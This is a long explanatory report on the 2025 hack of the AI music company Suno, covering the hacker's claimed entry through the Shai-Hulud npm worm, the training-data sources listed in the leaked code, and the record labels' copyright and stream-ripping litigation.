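# The Suno hack disclosed in July 2026 and Suno's response

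## Suno and what was known about its training data before the leak

In November 2025 a hacker broke into Suno, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose AI generates songs from written descriptions, and took source code and customer records. The hack became public almost eight months later, on 15 July 2026, when 404 Media published *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*. The hacker had given the technology news site some of the stolen data. Have I Been Pwned's *Suno* (2026), an entry of 20 July in Troy Hunt's catalogue of breached datasets, dates the break-in to 25 November 2025. Suno's spokesperson gave the same month in a statement that appears in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals*.

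The code drew attention because it listed sources of Suno's training data, the recordings, lyrics and descriptions that an AI model learns from. By then, Suno and the record industry had been in court over this data for two years, and a fair amount about it was already public.

### The company

Suno generates a complete song, including vocals, from a prompt within seconds. UMG Recordings' *Complaint* (2024), filed by record labels suing the company, traces its origins to a group who had worked together at the AI business Kensho Technologies. The group released a test version in July 2023, at first through the chat platform Discord. In 2024, free users could make ten songs a day, while subscribers paid $8 or $24 a month for more songs and the right to use them commercially.

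Suno had just over 10 million users in August 2024. Two days after the hack became public, Lazarus (2026) reported in Fortune that more than 100 million people had used the service at some point. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reported that Suno had more than 2 million paying subscribers and, as of February 2026, annual recurring revenue (subscription income scaled up to a full year) of over $300 million. According to The Statesman, that revenue was $50 million at the start of 2025. In June 2026, Suno's chief executive, Shulman, announced a funding round of more than $400 million in *The Next Chapter for Suno* (2026). The round valued the company at $5.4 billion, over twice its value seven months earlier.

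### How a song generator learns from recordings

In its answer to the labels' lawsuit, Suno (2024) said its model is a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Engineers showed it tens of millions of recordings, from which it derived statistics about which sounds tend to occur in which kinds of music, how a pop song is usually structured, or how the drum beat in country differs from the one in hip-hop. The model stores these patterns as numbers called parameters, of which the labels say there are billions. Training adjusts these numbers until the model produces audio that resembles the recordings. Suno also collected text descriptions to pair with the recordings, which allows the model to connect a phrase like "new wave synth-pop" with a particular sound.

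Suno says that its finished model is not a library of samples that it pastes together, but building the model requires making many copies of recordings. According to the labels, engineers first copy the recordings, then remove unwanted or duplicate material, convert the rest to a standard format, and convert it again into units that the model can process. Suno accepted this outline but denied the details. The copies matter legally even if no human ever listens to them, because copyright law gives the owner the exclusive right to make copies.

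At this scale nobody collects songs by hand. AI developers rely on scraping, which means collecting large amounts of material from websites automatically.

### The labels' suit of June 2024 and Suno's admission

On 24 June 2024, record companies belonging to Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno for copyright infringement in federal court in Massachusetts. Their trade group, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), managed the case along with a parallel one against Udio, a rival song generator.

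The labels did not have access to the training data at that point. One Suno co-founder had called it a "mix of proprietary and public data", and in letters before the suit the company had refused to say more, saying the contents were confidential business information. The labels therefore used Suno's output as evidence. They gave Suno the lyrics of well-known records, plus a description of the era and style, and collected results that resembled the originals, including 29 for Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode". They printed musical scores side by side to show matching notes.

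This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Suno pointed out in reply, Spotify carries hundreds of recordings of "Johnny B. Goode", and a model could pick up the tune and rhythm from any of them. Another example in the complaint is stronger evidence. Some music producers mark their work with a short spoken or sung tag, and one Suno song opened with the tag of the producer CashMoneyAP although the prompt had not mentioned him. A cover version would not normally carry a producer's tag. However, a tag points only to a producer's work in general, not to the specific recording that Suno copied or the website that supplied it.

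In its 1 August 2024 answer to the labels' lawsuit, Suno stated that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, "abiding by paywalls, password protections, and the like". It said the data contained tens of millions of recordings, "presumably" including recordings that the labels own.

The RIAA called this a major concession, and it was. Suno admitted what kind of material it had used and roughly how much, but it did not confirm that it had copied any particular song or name any website. 404 Media's *AI Music Generator Suno Admits It Was Trained on ‘Essentially All Music’* noted at the time that the filing did not explain exactly how Suno had scraped the songs. The phrase about paywalls drew less attention in 2024 than in July 2026, when the leaked code was found to include the names of services that charge for access.

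### Fair use

Suno could admit the copying and still argue fair use, the US rule that allows some copying of protected works without permission. Judges decide each case by weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

Suno argues that its training copies are an intermediate step, which the public never sees, in making a product that does not itself infringe. It says courts have allowed such copying before, for instance when Google scanned whole libraries to build a searchable index of books, and when a video game maker copied a console's code to write competing games for it. Suno also argues that US law protects a sound recording only against reuse of the actual recorded sounds, so a new recording may closely imitate an old one without infringing the rights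 in it. The labels have never claimed in this case that Suno's songs infringe, only that the training copies do.

The labels' reply is mainly about the market. UMG Recordings' *First Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that Suno copied entire recordings for profit, to produce music that serves the same purpose as the labels' own and competes with it for listeners. The labels also license their catalogues to technology companies, and that business suffers if an AI company can take the same recordings for free. The two sides therefore disagree most about the comparison with Google's index, because the labels think a song generator replaces songs in a way that a search index does not replace books. Suno can answer that the console case also involved a direct competitor.

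### The stream-ripping claim of September 2025

On 19 September 2025 the labels asked the court for permission to add a claim about how Suno had obtained the recordings. They alleged that Suno had stream-ripped them from YouTube, which means turning audio that the service only streams into files that the user can keep.

Two events that month led to the request. The ICMP, an international body of music publishers, had given Billboard a dossier with private datasets that it said showed Suno and Udio scraping YouTube. Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, had just agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Music Business Worldwide directly linked that settlement to the timing of the labels' request.

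The September 2025 filing was a proposed amended complaint, though press reports often describe it as an amended complaint. Suno opposed it, and the court did not allow it until 18 August 2026. The labels filed the final version a week later. When the hack became public in July, the accusation had been circulating for ten months but was not yet formally part of the case.

According to the labels, each YouTube video has two addresses, one for the page and one for the media file. Users see the page address, but YouTube hides the file address with a scrambling method that it changes periodically, known as the "rolling cipher". Free programs such as yt-dlp can still download the file. The labels say that Suno used yt-dlp and a similar tool to do this, and that doing so broke the anti-circumvention rule in section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical protections on copyrighted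 works.

A fair-use defence does not by itself defeat a section 1201 claim. Fair use excuses copying that would otherwise infringe, but section 1201 makes bypassing the protection unlawful in its own right, whatever happens to the file afterwards. "The violation lies in the circumvention, not the reason for it," the labels wrote, as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Labels fire back at Suno’s attempt to dismiss YouTube stream-ripping claims*. If the labels are right, Suno could win on fair use and still owe up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. In a brief for a separate case, which Music Business Worldwide covered, Suno and Udio warned that treating stream ripping as illegal under section 1201 threatens fair use, because a right to copy is of little use to someone who may not access the material.

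Suno did not deny ripping music from YouTube and argued that the practice is legal, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno urges court to throw out record labels’ ‘stream-ripping’ allegations*. Its argument depends on Section 1201's distinction between access controls, which keep people from reaching a work, and copy controls, which keep them from duplicating it. The statute bans the sale of tools designed to defeat either kind, but it bans the act of bypassing only for access controls. Suno reasoned that YouTube's cipher must be a copy control because anyone can listen to music on the site for free.

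In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, the judge, Saylor (2026), was not persuaded that the point is so easy. He compared YouTube with encrypted DVDs. Anybody may watch a DVD on a licensed player, but an appeals court has held that decrypting the disc with other software is still circumvention. He contrasted them with a case about printers, in which the court reasoned that a lock on the back door does not control access to a house whose front door has no lock. Which comparison fits depends on whether YouTube's own player must also get past the cipher to play a song. The judge thought it reasonable to infer that it must, but left the matter to be proved. He also left open how yt-dlp works, since a program that unlocks the file with a key YouTube itself issues may not be bypassing anything.

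That ruling came after the leak, but Suno already had reason to take the claim seriously. In April 2026, another federal judge, Alvin Hellerstein, refused to dismiss the same accusation against Udio, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026).

### Warner's settlement of November 2025

By then Warner, one of the three major groups, had left the case. It settled with Suno in late November 2025, within days of the break-in. Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno* reports that Suno agreed to launch new models built on licensed music in 2026 and to retire its existing models when it did. Suno also agreed to end downloads for free users and cap them for paying ones. Artists can choose whether Suno may use their names, voices and compositions in new AI songs. Suno also bought Songkick, a concert-listing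 service, from Warner.

These terms concern future models. The two companies did not say which Warner recordings the existing models had been trained on, and Universal and Sony continued the suit.

### What outsiders could not see

The remaining plaintiffs knew much more than the public did. In May 2025, Suno told the labels in written answers to their questions that it had downloaded audio from YouTube, and named the tools it had used. Bloomberg Law's *Record Labels Ask to Add ‘Stream Ripping’ Claim in AI Music Suit* (2025) noted that parts of the motion that followed in September were blacked out in the public version. By May 2026, Universal and Sony had used audio fingerprinting, which recognises a recording from its sound, to identify 61,026 of their recordings in the training data. The suit had until then covered 560.

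Suno itself published little about its training data. California requires AI developers to describe the data they train on, and Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure (Text to Speech)*, which covers its speech models, refers only to public audio files on "third-party websites on the open internet".

By early July 2026, it was publicly known that Suno had trained on tens of millions of recordings and had not denied taking music from YouTube. On 29 June, the music-licensing platform Jamendo had also accused Suno of training on a dataset of about 55,600 tracks without paying for a commercial licence. There was no public list of the other sites Suno had used, and outsiders could not tell how much of the music came from YouTube. The files the hacker gave to 404 Media listed Deezer, Genius and the stock library Pond5 alongside YouTube Music, and recorded how many hours of audio Suno had taken from each.

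## How the hacker got in, November 2025

Nearly everything known about how the hacker got into Suno comes from the hacker, who uses the name "ellie.191". They told 404 Media that they had hacked a single employee using Shai-Hulud, a worm (a malicious program that spreads by itself). It steals developers' logins for GitHub, where many companies keep their source code, and for the cloud services on which companies run their products. According to the security news site CyberInsider, the hacker said they then got into Suno's source code, internal datasets and customer records. The customer records included email addresses or phone numbers, depending on how people had signed up, and payment details from Stripe, which processes Suno's payments.

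The hacker gave no particular reason for choosing Suno, telling 404 Media, "I like to hack anything and everything." Nobody has reported a ransom demand or a sale of the data. The closest thing to evidence about a ransom is a remark in CPO Magazine's *AI Music Generating Platform Suno Data Breach Affects over 55 Million People* that Suno had not disclosed a demand. CybersecAsia's *Remixing music, leaking data* (2026) cites Troy Hunt of Have I Been Pwned as confirming on 19 July that the customer dataset had begun to circulate publicly in the preceding days. Teiss' *Suno data breach exposed personal information of more than 55 million users* says the data appeared online before 404 Media's article of 15 July. Neither outlet names the person who released it. It is also unknown where the data was during the eight months before its release and who else had a copy.

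### How Shai-Hulud worked

For common tasks, programmers usually download packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that other people maintain. npm is the largest collection of packages for the programming language JavaScript. Packages often rely on other packages, so installing one can bring in dozens that the programmer never chose. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with a package and waits for companies to install it.

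The worm may have started with fake emails. Unit 42 (2025), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, thinks the attacker posed as npm and asked developers to update their login settings. A developer who fell for it gave the attacker the ability to publish new versions of their packages, and the attacker published versions containing the worm.

Once a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched their machine for credentials. *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft* (Hicks, 2025), written for the risk consultancy Kroll, explains that the worm used TruffleHog, a legitimate tool that recognises more than 800 types of secret. It mainly looked for GitHub tokens and keys to Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services. A token is a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password, usually without a second login step, so anyone who copies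 it can act as its owner.

The worm then used the developer's npm token to publish infected versions of the packages that developer maintained, up to 100 in the worm's November version. When other developers installed these packages, the cycle repeated automatically.

The worm also published the credentials it had stolen, putting them in a public repository (a folder of code on GitHub) that it created under the victim's account. In the first wave, it also made copies of organisations' private repositories public, according to the cloud security company Wiz. In the second wave, all of the new repositories had the same description, which Hicks thinks was probably meant to make them easier to find.

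Because the worm published the credentials it stole, anyone who searched GitHub at the right time could have picked up credentials left there by somebody else's worm. This complicates the hacker's story, since hacking an employee "using" the worm suggests that ellie.191 was spreading it. According to the security vendor Rescana, the software security company Socket said the day after 404 Media's report that the hacker may have planted the worm or may only have reused credentials from the dump. Reusing them would have taken far less skill and would also fit the stated lack of motive, since a person browsing stolen credentials does not need to have picked Suno in advance.

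### The waves of September and November 2025

Socket disclosed the first wave on 15 September 2025, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025). On 23 September, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) reported over 180 infected packages, while *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert issued the same day by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reported over 500. By November, Hicks put the total for the first wave at more than 700.

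The second wave was faster. The Hacker News (2025) reported that attackers uploaded the infected packages, including popular ones from the software companies Zapier, PostHog and Postman, between 21 and 23 November. This version of the worm ran before a package had finished installing, and Unit 42 found that this let it reach both developers' machines and the automated servers that companies use to build and test software. If it could not steal any credentials or find a way to send them out, it tried to delete the user's files. Security Boulevard's *The Latest Shai-Hulud Malware is Faster and More Dangerous* (2025) reported that about 1,000 new repositories of stolen data were appearing every 30 minutes.

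Datadog Security Labs, the research arm of a monitoring software company, counted 796 infected packages that together had more than 20 million downloads a week. The last one it saw was uploaded at 6 p.m. UTC on 24 November.

The worm exposed the credentials of hundreds of developers, perhaps somewhat more, which is far fewer than the headlines suggested. According to the hacker, a Suno employee was one of them. Unit 42 counted more than 25,000 repositories of stolen data, and IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* cites a Wiz analysis of 30,000, but as Hicks pointed out, the worm often created many repositories for the same developer. Unit 42 traced its 25,000 to about 350 GitHub users, or roughly 70 each. Datadog estimated that over 500 users from more than 150 organisations were affected, and called that a lower bound.

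### Which wave reached Suno

The hacker is not reported to have said when the employee's credentials were stolen, and the date cannot be inferred from the worm's name, because attackers have kept reusing Shai-Hulud. The internet infrastructure company Akamai reports another appearance in December 2025, and The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) describes a case from October 2026.

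The second wave fits best. Have I Been Pwned dates the break-in to 25 November, one day after the last infected package that Datadog saw. If the second wave was the source, the employee installed an infected package between 21 and 24 November, the worm posted the credentials, and the hacker was inside Suno by the 25th. That is quick, but the worm stole and posted credentials automatically. Unit 42 says the second wave was first reported in "early November", which would leave more time. This is probably a mistake, because the other researchers' dates start on 21 November and Unit 42 added the second wave to its report only on the 25th.

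The hacker could have used a token stolen in the September wave to get in in November, since a stolen token works until it expires or someone cancels it. CISA urged organisations in September to replace all developer credentials immediately for this reason, but a company that had not noticed an infection might not have done so.

The Have I Been Pwned entry does not explain where its date of 25 November comes from. It could be the day the hacker first got in, or the day they copied the customer data, in which case they may have got in earlier. Suno says it identified the incident in November, so if the hacker did get in on the 25th, Suno noticed within five days.

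### Why one employee's credentials could be enough

A GitHub token gives access to whatever its owner is allowed to read. In a young company that can be most of the code, including projects nobody has worked on for years. This would explain why the hacker got files that appear to date from 2023 and 2024.

In a later case at the security company CrowdSec, somebody used a single token linked to another attack on npm packages to copy about 170 private repositories, according to The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026). The token belonged to a former employee's account.

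Companies normally keep customer records in a cloud database, not on GitHub, so the hacker would have needed a different credential to reach them. Shai-Hulud searched the same machine for both GitHub and cloud credentials. Unit 42 warned that stolen cloud keys could lead to the theft of stored files and whole databases, and SentinelOne's *Defending Against Sha1-Hulud* described stolen cloud secrets as a way into the rest of a company's cloud systems. The code itself can also provide access, because programmers sometimes leave keys in it by mistake.

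Stripe keeps payment data on its own systems, so to get the Stripe records the hacker needed either a key to Suno's Stripe account or a copy that Suno had made. The stolen card details are limited to the card type, expiry date and last four digits. Stripe shows these details to merchants, so they are consistent with both explanations.

Companies can limit this kind of damage by giving each employee access only to what they need. Seemant Sehgal, the head of the security company BreachLock, told CPO Magazine that the variety of the stolen data raised "serious questions about internal segmentation", meaning the barriers between a company's systems. Sehgal was commenting from outside Suno, but his inference is reasonable if, as the hacker claims, one employee's credentials led to the code, the customer list and payment records. It is weaker if that employee was a senior engineer who needed access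 to all three.

### What others have confirmed

404 Media looked at the stolen source code and checked a sample of customer records supplied by the hacker. Some of the people in the sample confirmed that they had signed up to Suno with their phone numbers. Have I Been Pwned later obtained the customer dataset and marked it as verified, which according to CyberInsider gives a high degree of confidence that the data is real and came from Suno. These checks make it very likely that ellie.191 had access to Suno's data, or at least a copy of it, but they don't establish how the hacker got it. A hacker who had guessed a password or bribed an employee would have had the same files, and Shai-Hulud was well known by July 2026, so a hacker could have named it to a journalist without having used it.

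A Suno spokesperson confirmed to 404 Media that the company had determined in November 2025 that it was the subject of "a limited security incident that was quickly contained", which primarily involved outdated source code. Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code* reprinted the statement. The statement does not mention Shai-Hulud, GitHub or an employee, or give the length of time the hacker had access. Even if "quickly contained" means that Suno cut off the hacker within hours of noticing them, they could have had access before then, and they evidently had time to copy the customer data.

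| Step | Hacker's claim | Independent support | Suno's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud infected one employee | Yes | None, though the November wave fits the date | No comment on the route |
| Stolen credentials gave access to Suno's systems | Yes | None | No comment on the route |
| The hacker took source code | Yes | 404 Media saw the code | Confirmed that the incident involved outdated code |
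| The hacker took customer records | Yes | Customers in the sample confirmed details; Have I Been Pwned verified the dataset | Confirmed that it involved limited customer information |

News reports differed in how far they accepted the hacker's claim about the worm. CybersecAsia called the breach "worm-driven" in its summary. SC Media's *Suno AI music generator reportedly hacked, source code allegedly reveals data scraping* (2026) more cautiously wrote that the hacker "reportedly" got in through a supply-chain attack. CPO Magazine described the method as a mystery. The only known source for the worm is what the hacker told 404 Media, so these differences do not reflect different evidence. CPO Magazine is right that nobody has confirmed the method, but calling it a mystery is too strong because the hacker's claim is specific and plausible.

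Customers who sued Suno over the breach have not given a technical account of it either. One of their complaints calls the attack method "a known risk", according to Complete Music Update's *Two class action lawsuits filed over Suno’s big data breach* (2026). That description is fair if the method was Shai-Hulud, because CISA had warned about the worm two months earlier. It had advised companies to use package versions from before 16 September, which would have kept out the versions that attackers infected in November.

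Rescana reviewed the public material again on 14 September 2026 and found no notice about the incident from Suno and no published technical traces of the break-in, such as malware files or the addresses of the hacker's servers. Wiz analysed the stolen data that the worm posted in November 2025, so a researcher with access to those records could still test the claim by looking for a Suno employee among the victims. Suno may already know whether the claim is true. After the first customer lawsuits, it said that it had hired an outside cybersecurity expert to audit its initial findings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Five things to know about Suno’s data breach*.

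## What the leaked source code shows

The files the hacker shared with 404 Media include source code that appears to date from 2023 and 2024, when Suno was releasing its first song generators. The code contains instructions for scraping and notes on how much audio Suno had collected. Many of the published figures come from comments, which are notes that programmers leave in code and that don't affect how it runs.

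Comments like these are fairly good evidence, because an engineer who writes down the size of a dataset for colleagues has little reason to exaggerate it or disguise its source. However, comments may be out of date, and some describe plans. In one file, a comment lists seven sources that the program will pull from and adds that "non-music will be filtered out". A file named "youtube_music" records that Suno had already taken in 2,013,545 music clips as of the file's last update.

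### The nine datasets

Another file gives the sizes of nine datasets in hours. The labels below are Suno's, as 404 Media quoted them. Some are abbreviations, so the last column gives the most likely reading.

| Label in the code | Hours | Share of total | What the source is |
|---|---|---|---|
| ytm_tagged | 152,162 | 39.9% | Apparently YouTube Music again, with descriptive tags attached |
| youtube_music | 113,879 | 29.8% | YouTube Music, Google's music streaming service |
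| pond5_music | 62,117 | 16.3% | Pond5, a library that sells stock music for films and advertisements |
| imslp | 19,514 | 5.1% | International Music Score Library Project, a free library of sheet music that also hosts recordings |
| genius_hq | 17,615 | 4.6% | Genius, a website for song lyrics |
| deezer | 12,287 | 3.2% | Deezer, a subscription streaming service |
| jamendo | 3,726 | 1.0% | Jamendo, a platform that licenses music by independent artists |
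| free sound | 410 | 0.1% | Freesound, a library of sounds that its users upload |
| musescore_lyrics | 103 | 0.03% | Apparently MuseScore, a site where people share sheet music |
| **Total** | **381,813** | **100%** | |

Playing all of this without a break would take about 43.6 years if no recording appears twice, but some probably do. The two largest datasets both seem to come from YouTube Music, and one may be partly a tagged copy of the other. If everything in youtube_music were also in ytm_tagged, the total would fall to 267,934 hours, or about 30.6 years. A hit song could also be in the Deezer and Genius datasets.

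YouTube Music accounts for 70% of the audio if its two datasets don't overlap and 57% if the larger one contains the smaller. Deezer and Genius, which are in 404 Media's headline, contributed much less. Pond5 is not in the headline but has about twice as many hours as those two combined.

Most of the "clips" Suno collected were probably whole songs. Dividing 113,879 hours by 2,013,545 clips gives an average of about 3.4 minutes, the length of an ordinary pop song. This average is approximate because the two numbers come from different files, which engineers may have updated at different times. If the dataset had grown to three million clips by the time somebody recorded the hours, the average would be 2.3 minutes.

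A similar calculation works for Jamendo, which is suing Suno over a dataset of roughly 55,600 tracks. Divided among that many tracks, the 3,726 hours in the code average about four minutes each, a normal length for a song. The code may well refer to the dataset in Jamendo's suit, but another collection of Jamendo's music could be about the same size.

The share of Pond5's library that Suno took is harder to estimate. Pond5 says it holds 2.5 million music tracks, and according to Music Business Worldwide, 404 Media reported that Suno's data suggested Suno had taken a substantial portion of them. At 3.4 minutes per track, 62,117 hours would be about 1.1 million tracks, or 44% of the library. But stock music is often short, and if the average track lasted a minute and a half, the same hours would cover nearly the whole library. The library may also have been smaller in 2023 and 2024, which would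 make the share larger. The portion would be substantial under any of these assumptions.

### How much of Suno's training data is on the list

In 2024 Suno told the court that it had trained on "tens of millions of recordings". That means at least 20 million, so the two million YouTube Music clips are at most a tenth of the total. If the recordings in all nine listed datasets lasted 3.4 minutes on average, there would be about 6.7 million of them, a third of 20 million.

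The leak therefore probably covers only part of what Suno collected, and 404 Media described it as showing the scope of "at least some of the scraping". Suno may have had other datasets that the hacker did not get or share, and it may have kept collecting after the comments were written.

The gap could be smaller than it looks, though, if Suno counted excerpts as recordings. *The Millions of Songs Mashed into AI-Generated Music*, a June 2026 article in The Atlantic, reports that Google trained a music model in 2022 on 44 million tracks totaling 42 years of audio. That is about 30 seconds per track, so Google must have used excerpts. Suno's nine datasets have almost the same total length, and if Suno had also cut its recordings into 30-second excerpts, it would have had about 46 million of them.

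Recordings in the youtube_music dataset average 3.4 minutes, which is evidence against this. For the list to reach 20 million recordings, the recordings in the other eight datasets would have to average less than a minute. That is possible for Freesound, which has many short sound effects, but Freesound is a tiny part of the total. It is much less likely for the second YouTube Music dataset, which makes up more than half of the remaining hours.

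The exact number of files would settle the question, but it is not public. The labels know the number because Suno had to let them examine its training data. In the spring of 2026, they redacted it from their court papers as a precaution. Suno then asked the court to keep it sealed, arguing that competitors could benefit from it. The labels opposed this, saying the public has a right to see the scale of the copying, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony urge court to reject Suno's bid*.

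### How Suno collected audio from YouTube

The code has more detail about YouTube than about any other source. According to 404 Media, it suggests that Suno scraped songs through proxies from Bright Data, a company that sells scraping tools and data. A proxy is a computer that passes on someone's requests, so that the website sees the proxy's internet address instead of that person's. A website can easily notice and block one address that requests two million songs, but it has more difficulty when thousands of addresses each request only a few.

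The Next Web's *A hack just showed how Suno's AI music was really built* described the purpose of the proxies as slipping "past YouTube's defences". That is a reasonable interpretation, since a scraper has few other reasons to pay for proxies on this scale. But proxies get around limits on the number of requests, which are a different defence from the rolling cipher in the labels' stream-ripping claim. A proxy hides who is requesting a file but doesn't unscramble the file's address. Suno would have needed a downloading program for that, with or without Bright Data.

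Other code searched YouTube for a cappella versions of songs, which 404 Media took to be a way of finding vocals. A model can learn vocals much more easily from a recording of the voice alone than from a finished song, where it has to separate the voice from the instruments. MusicRadar's *Suno scraped millions of songs from YouTube, Deezer and stock music libraries* went further, saying the data suggests Suno trained its vocal models on these versions. That would be the obvious reason to look for them, but the search code doesn't show whether Suno used them for training. None of the nine labels refers to a cappella recordings, so it is not known how many Suno found or whether it kept them in a separate dataset.

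### The podcast plan

404 Media reported that Suno also sought to download roughly a million hours of podcasts, and that it used PodcastIndex, an online directory, to identify 420,000 podcasts with at least five half-hour episodes.

These numbers are consistent, since five half-hour episodes from each of 420,000 podcasts come to 1.05 million hours. Many podcasts have run for hundreds of episodes, so downloading everything would have produced far more. Suno therefore seems to have planned to take about five episodes from each podcast, which would give it a very large number of different voices. The result would have been about 120 years of audio, nearly three times as much as the nine music datasets combined.

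Podcasts are also easier to collect than songs on a streaming service. Most publishers distribute them through RSS feeds, which are public lists of episodes with links that podcast apps use to download the audio files. The owner still has copyright in the episode, but a scraper usually doesn't have to unscramble an address to download it.

It is not known how much of the plan Suno carried out. The list of datasets does not include podcasts, and the comment about filtering out non-music suggests that they would have been of little use for the song generator. They would have been more useful for Suno's text-to-speech models, which include one called Bark. Suno says it trained these models on "millions of public audio files" that it had been collecting since autumn 2022. Five episodes from each of 420,000 podcasts would be 2.1 million files, which fits that description, but many other collections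 would fit it too, and no published evidence connects the podcasts with Bark.

### In what sense the code confirms the YouTube claim

404 Media wrote that the hacked data "confirms" the RIAA's accusation that Suno ripped songs directly from YouTube, and it does confirm the facts of the accusation. Suno's own engineers had labelled a dataset with the name of YouTube's music service, counted its clips and noted its length, and other code showed how they got songs from the site. Before the leak, the public evidence had come from Suno's opponents in the music industry, although Suno had admitted the ripping privately, in writing, to the labels.

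The confirmation depends on the code being genuine. 404 Media got it from an anonymous hacker, who could in principle have altered or invented comments in it. But Suno told 404 Media that the stolen code was outdated, and it would presumably have said so if it had found invented figures there. On 1 September 2026, Suno (2026) admitted in a court filing that it had used yt-dlp to obtain training audio from YouTube. That admission does not mention hours or clips, so the evidence for the amounts still comes from the leaked code.

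The code does not confirm that Suno broke the law. Comments about the size of a dataset cannot resolve the technical questions about YouTube's player and yt-dlp that Saylor left open when he allowed the section 1201 claim.

### What is unclear about Deezer, Genius and the other sources

The evidence for the other platforms is weaker. According to Music Business Worldwide, 404 Media reported that it was not clear from the files exactly how Suno had scraped these platforms. For most of them, the published evidence consists of a label and a number of hours.

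The audio did not necessarily come from the source named in its label. Genius is the clearest case because it does not host songs. A model that sings the words a user gives it has to learn how written words correspond to sung ones, which requires recordings paired with their lyrics. Suno may have taken the lyrics from Genius and the matching audio from somewhere else. The Apple Music and musescore_lyrics labels could have a similar meaning. Suno could conceivably have recorded tracks through Apple Music's website, where subscribers can play them, but the lyrics explanation is simpler.

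AI developers sometimes build datasets this way. *The Millions of Songs Mashed into AI-Generated Music* describes music datasets that contain only links to songs on YouTube or Spotify, not the audio itself. Developers then download the songs with automated tools. A dataset's name therefore may not identify the company its audio came from.

Suno might also have taken titles, genres or other information from Deezer and downloaded the songs from YouTube. UMG Recordings alleges that Suno got "many (if not all)" of the copyrighted recordings in its training data from YouTube. If all of them came from YouTube, none came from Deezer. But the labels were making a claim about YouTube and didn't need to describe Suno's other sources precisely, so this is only a weak reason to doubt that the Deezer audio came from Deezer.

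Deezer and Pond5 charge for access, while Suno says that it respected paywalls. That statement is false if Suno downloaded full songs from behind Deezer's paywall, but it could be true if Suno used only free samples or information about the songs. The 12,287 hours listed for Deezer could be about 217,000 full songs at 3.4 minutes each or about 1.5 million samples at 30 seconds each. A count of the files in the Deezer dataset, like the one 404 Media found for YouTube Music, would show which is more likely.

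The International Music Score Library Project and Freesound are less of a problem, because both let people download recordings for free and Suno could have got them without special tools. But many recordings on Freesound have licences that require users to credit the creator, and some licences prohibit commercial use.

### From a dataset to a model

The list does not prove that Suno trained a particular model on the audio, even where Suno clearly collected it. Ross (2026), in *AI music generator Suno scraped “millions of songs” from YouTube and Deezer*, wrote that Suno used over two million clips to train its models, but the file that 404 Media described records only that Suno had collected them. AI developers normally collect more data than they use. UMG Recordings alleges that Suno trained its models on only a portion of what it copied.

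One reason for caution about the 381,813-hour total is that the comment listing the sources the program will pull from names seven, and Pond5 and MuseScore are not among them. Without those two, the total is 319,593 hours before any filtering. Suno may have added Pond5 later or used its music for a different model. It could also have downloaded all 62,117 hours of Pond5 music and then decided that stock music was not worth using.

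The labels have much better evidence that Suno used their recordings, because their experts could examine the training data. UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Leave to Amend* (2026) describes the inspection, which began in April 2025 in a secure room at the office of Suno's lawyers. That November, the experts started making an audio fingerprint of each file, which took two visits totaling two weeks. Audible Magic, a company with a large database of fingerprints from copyright owners, then looked for matches.

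By January 2026 the experts had matched Suno's files to millions of recordings that companies affiliated with Universal or Sony had sent to Audible Magic. The labels later tried to add 61,026 of these recordings to their suit, a small selection of the matches. They explained that checking the ownership of every match would have delayed the case further.

This account comes from one side in a lawsuit, but the method is standard. Suno itself partners with Audible Magic to check the music its users upload. The labels had found millions of their recordings in Suno's training data six months before 404 Media published anything, so little of the evidence depends on the hacker.

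The published parts of the leaked code identify websites but no individual songs, so a musician cannot tell from the nine labels whether Suno trained on a particular track. The fingerprint results would show this for many tracks, though not which website a recording came from, since a song sounds the same on Deezer and YouTube. However, the experts removed other owners' details before giving the results to Universal and Sony, and the full list of matches is not public.

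### What the code says about Suno's current models

Suno followed its first test version with version 3 in March 2024, version 3.5 that May and version 4 that November. Code from 2023 and 2024 could have been used for any of these versions. 404 Media's figures are not linked to a specific version, so it is impossible to say, for example, whether version 3 was trained on 12,287 hours of audio from Deezer.

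According to Axios, Suno built its newest models, the v6 models of September 2026, from the ground up and trained them on licensed music from Warner and on data from its users. Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure*, which describes the training data for its music models, now refers to over 100 million music audio files and lists user content and licensed content as the main sources. That is far more files than the leaked list could contain, but the two figures cover different material, so the difference does not show how much Suno scraped after 2024.

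The old code is still relevant, though Suno calls it outdated and no longer in use. Discarding a program that collected training data does not remove the data's influence on models already trained with it. When the hack became public in July 2026, customers were using models that predated v6, and Suno has not said which of the nine datasets it used to train them.

The old recordings may also have influenced v6 indirectly. Axios reported that Suno used technical lessons from its earlier models and what it had learned about users' preferences. According to the disclosure, the amount of available data is consistent with the number of outputs people have generated, which suggests that much of the "user content" consists of songs made by Suno's own models. A new model that learns from those songs also learns indirectly from the recordings used to train the earlier models. *Sony Music and UMG say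 Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Universal and Sony have taken the matter to court, arguing that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music.

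## Who reported the leak and what each report added

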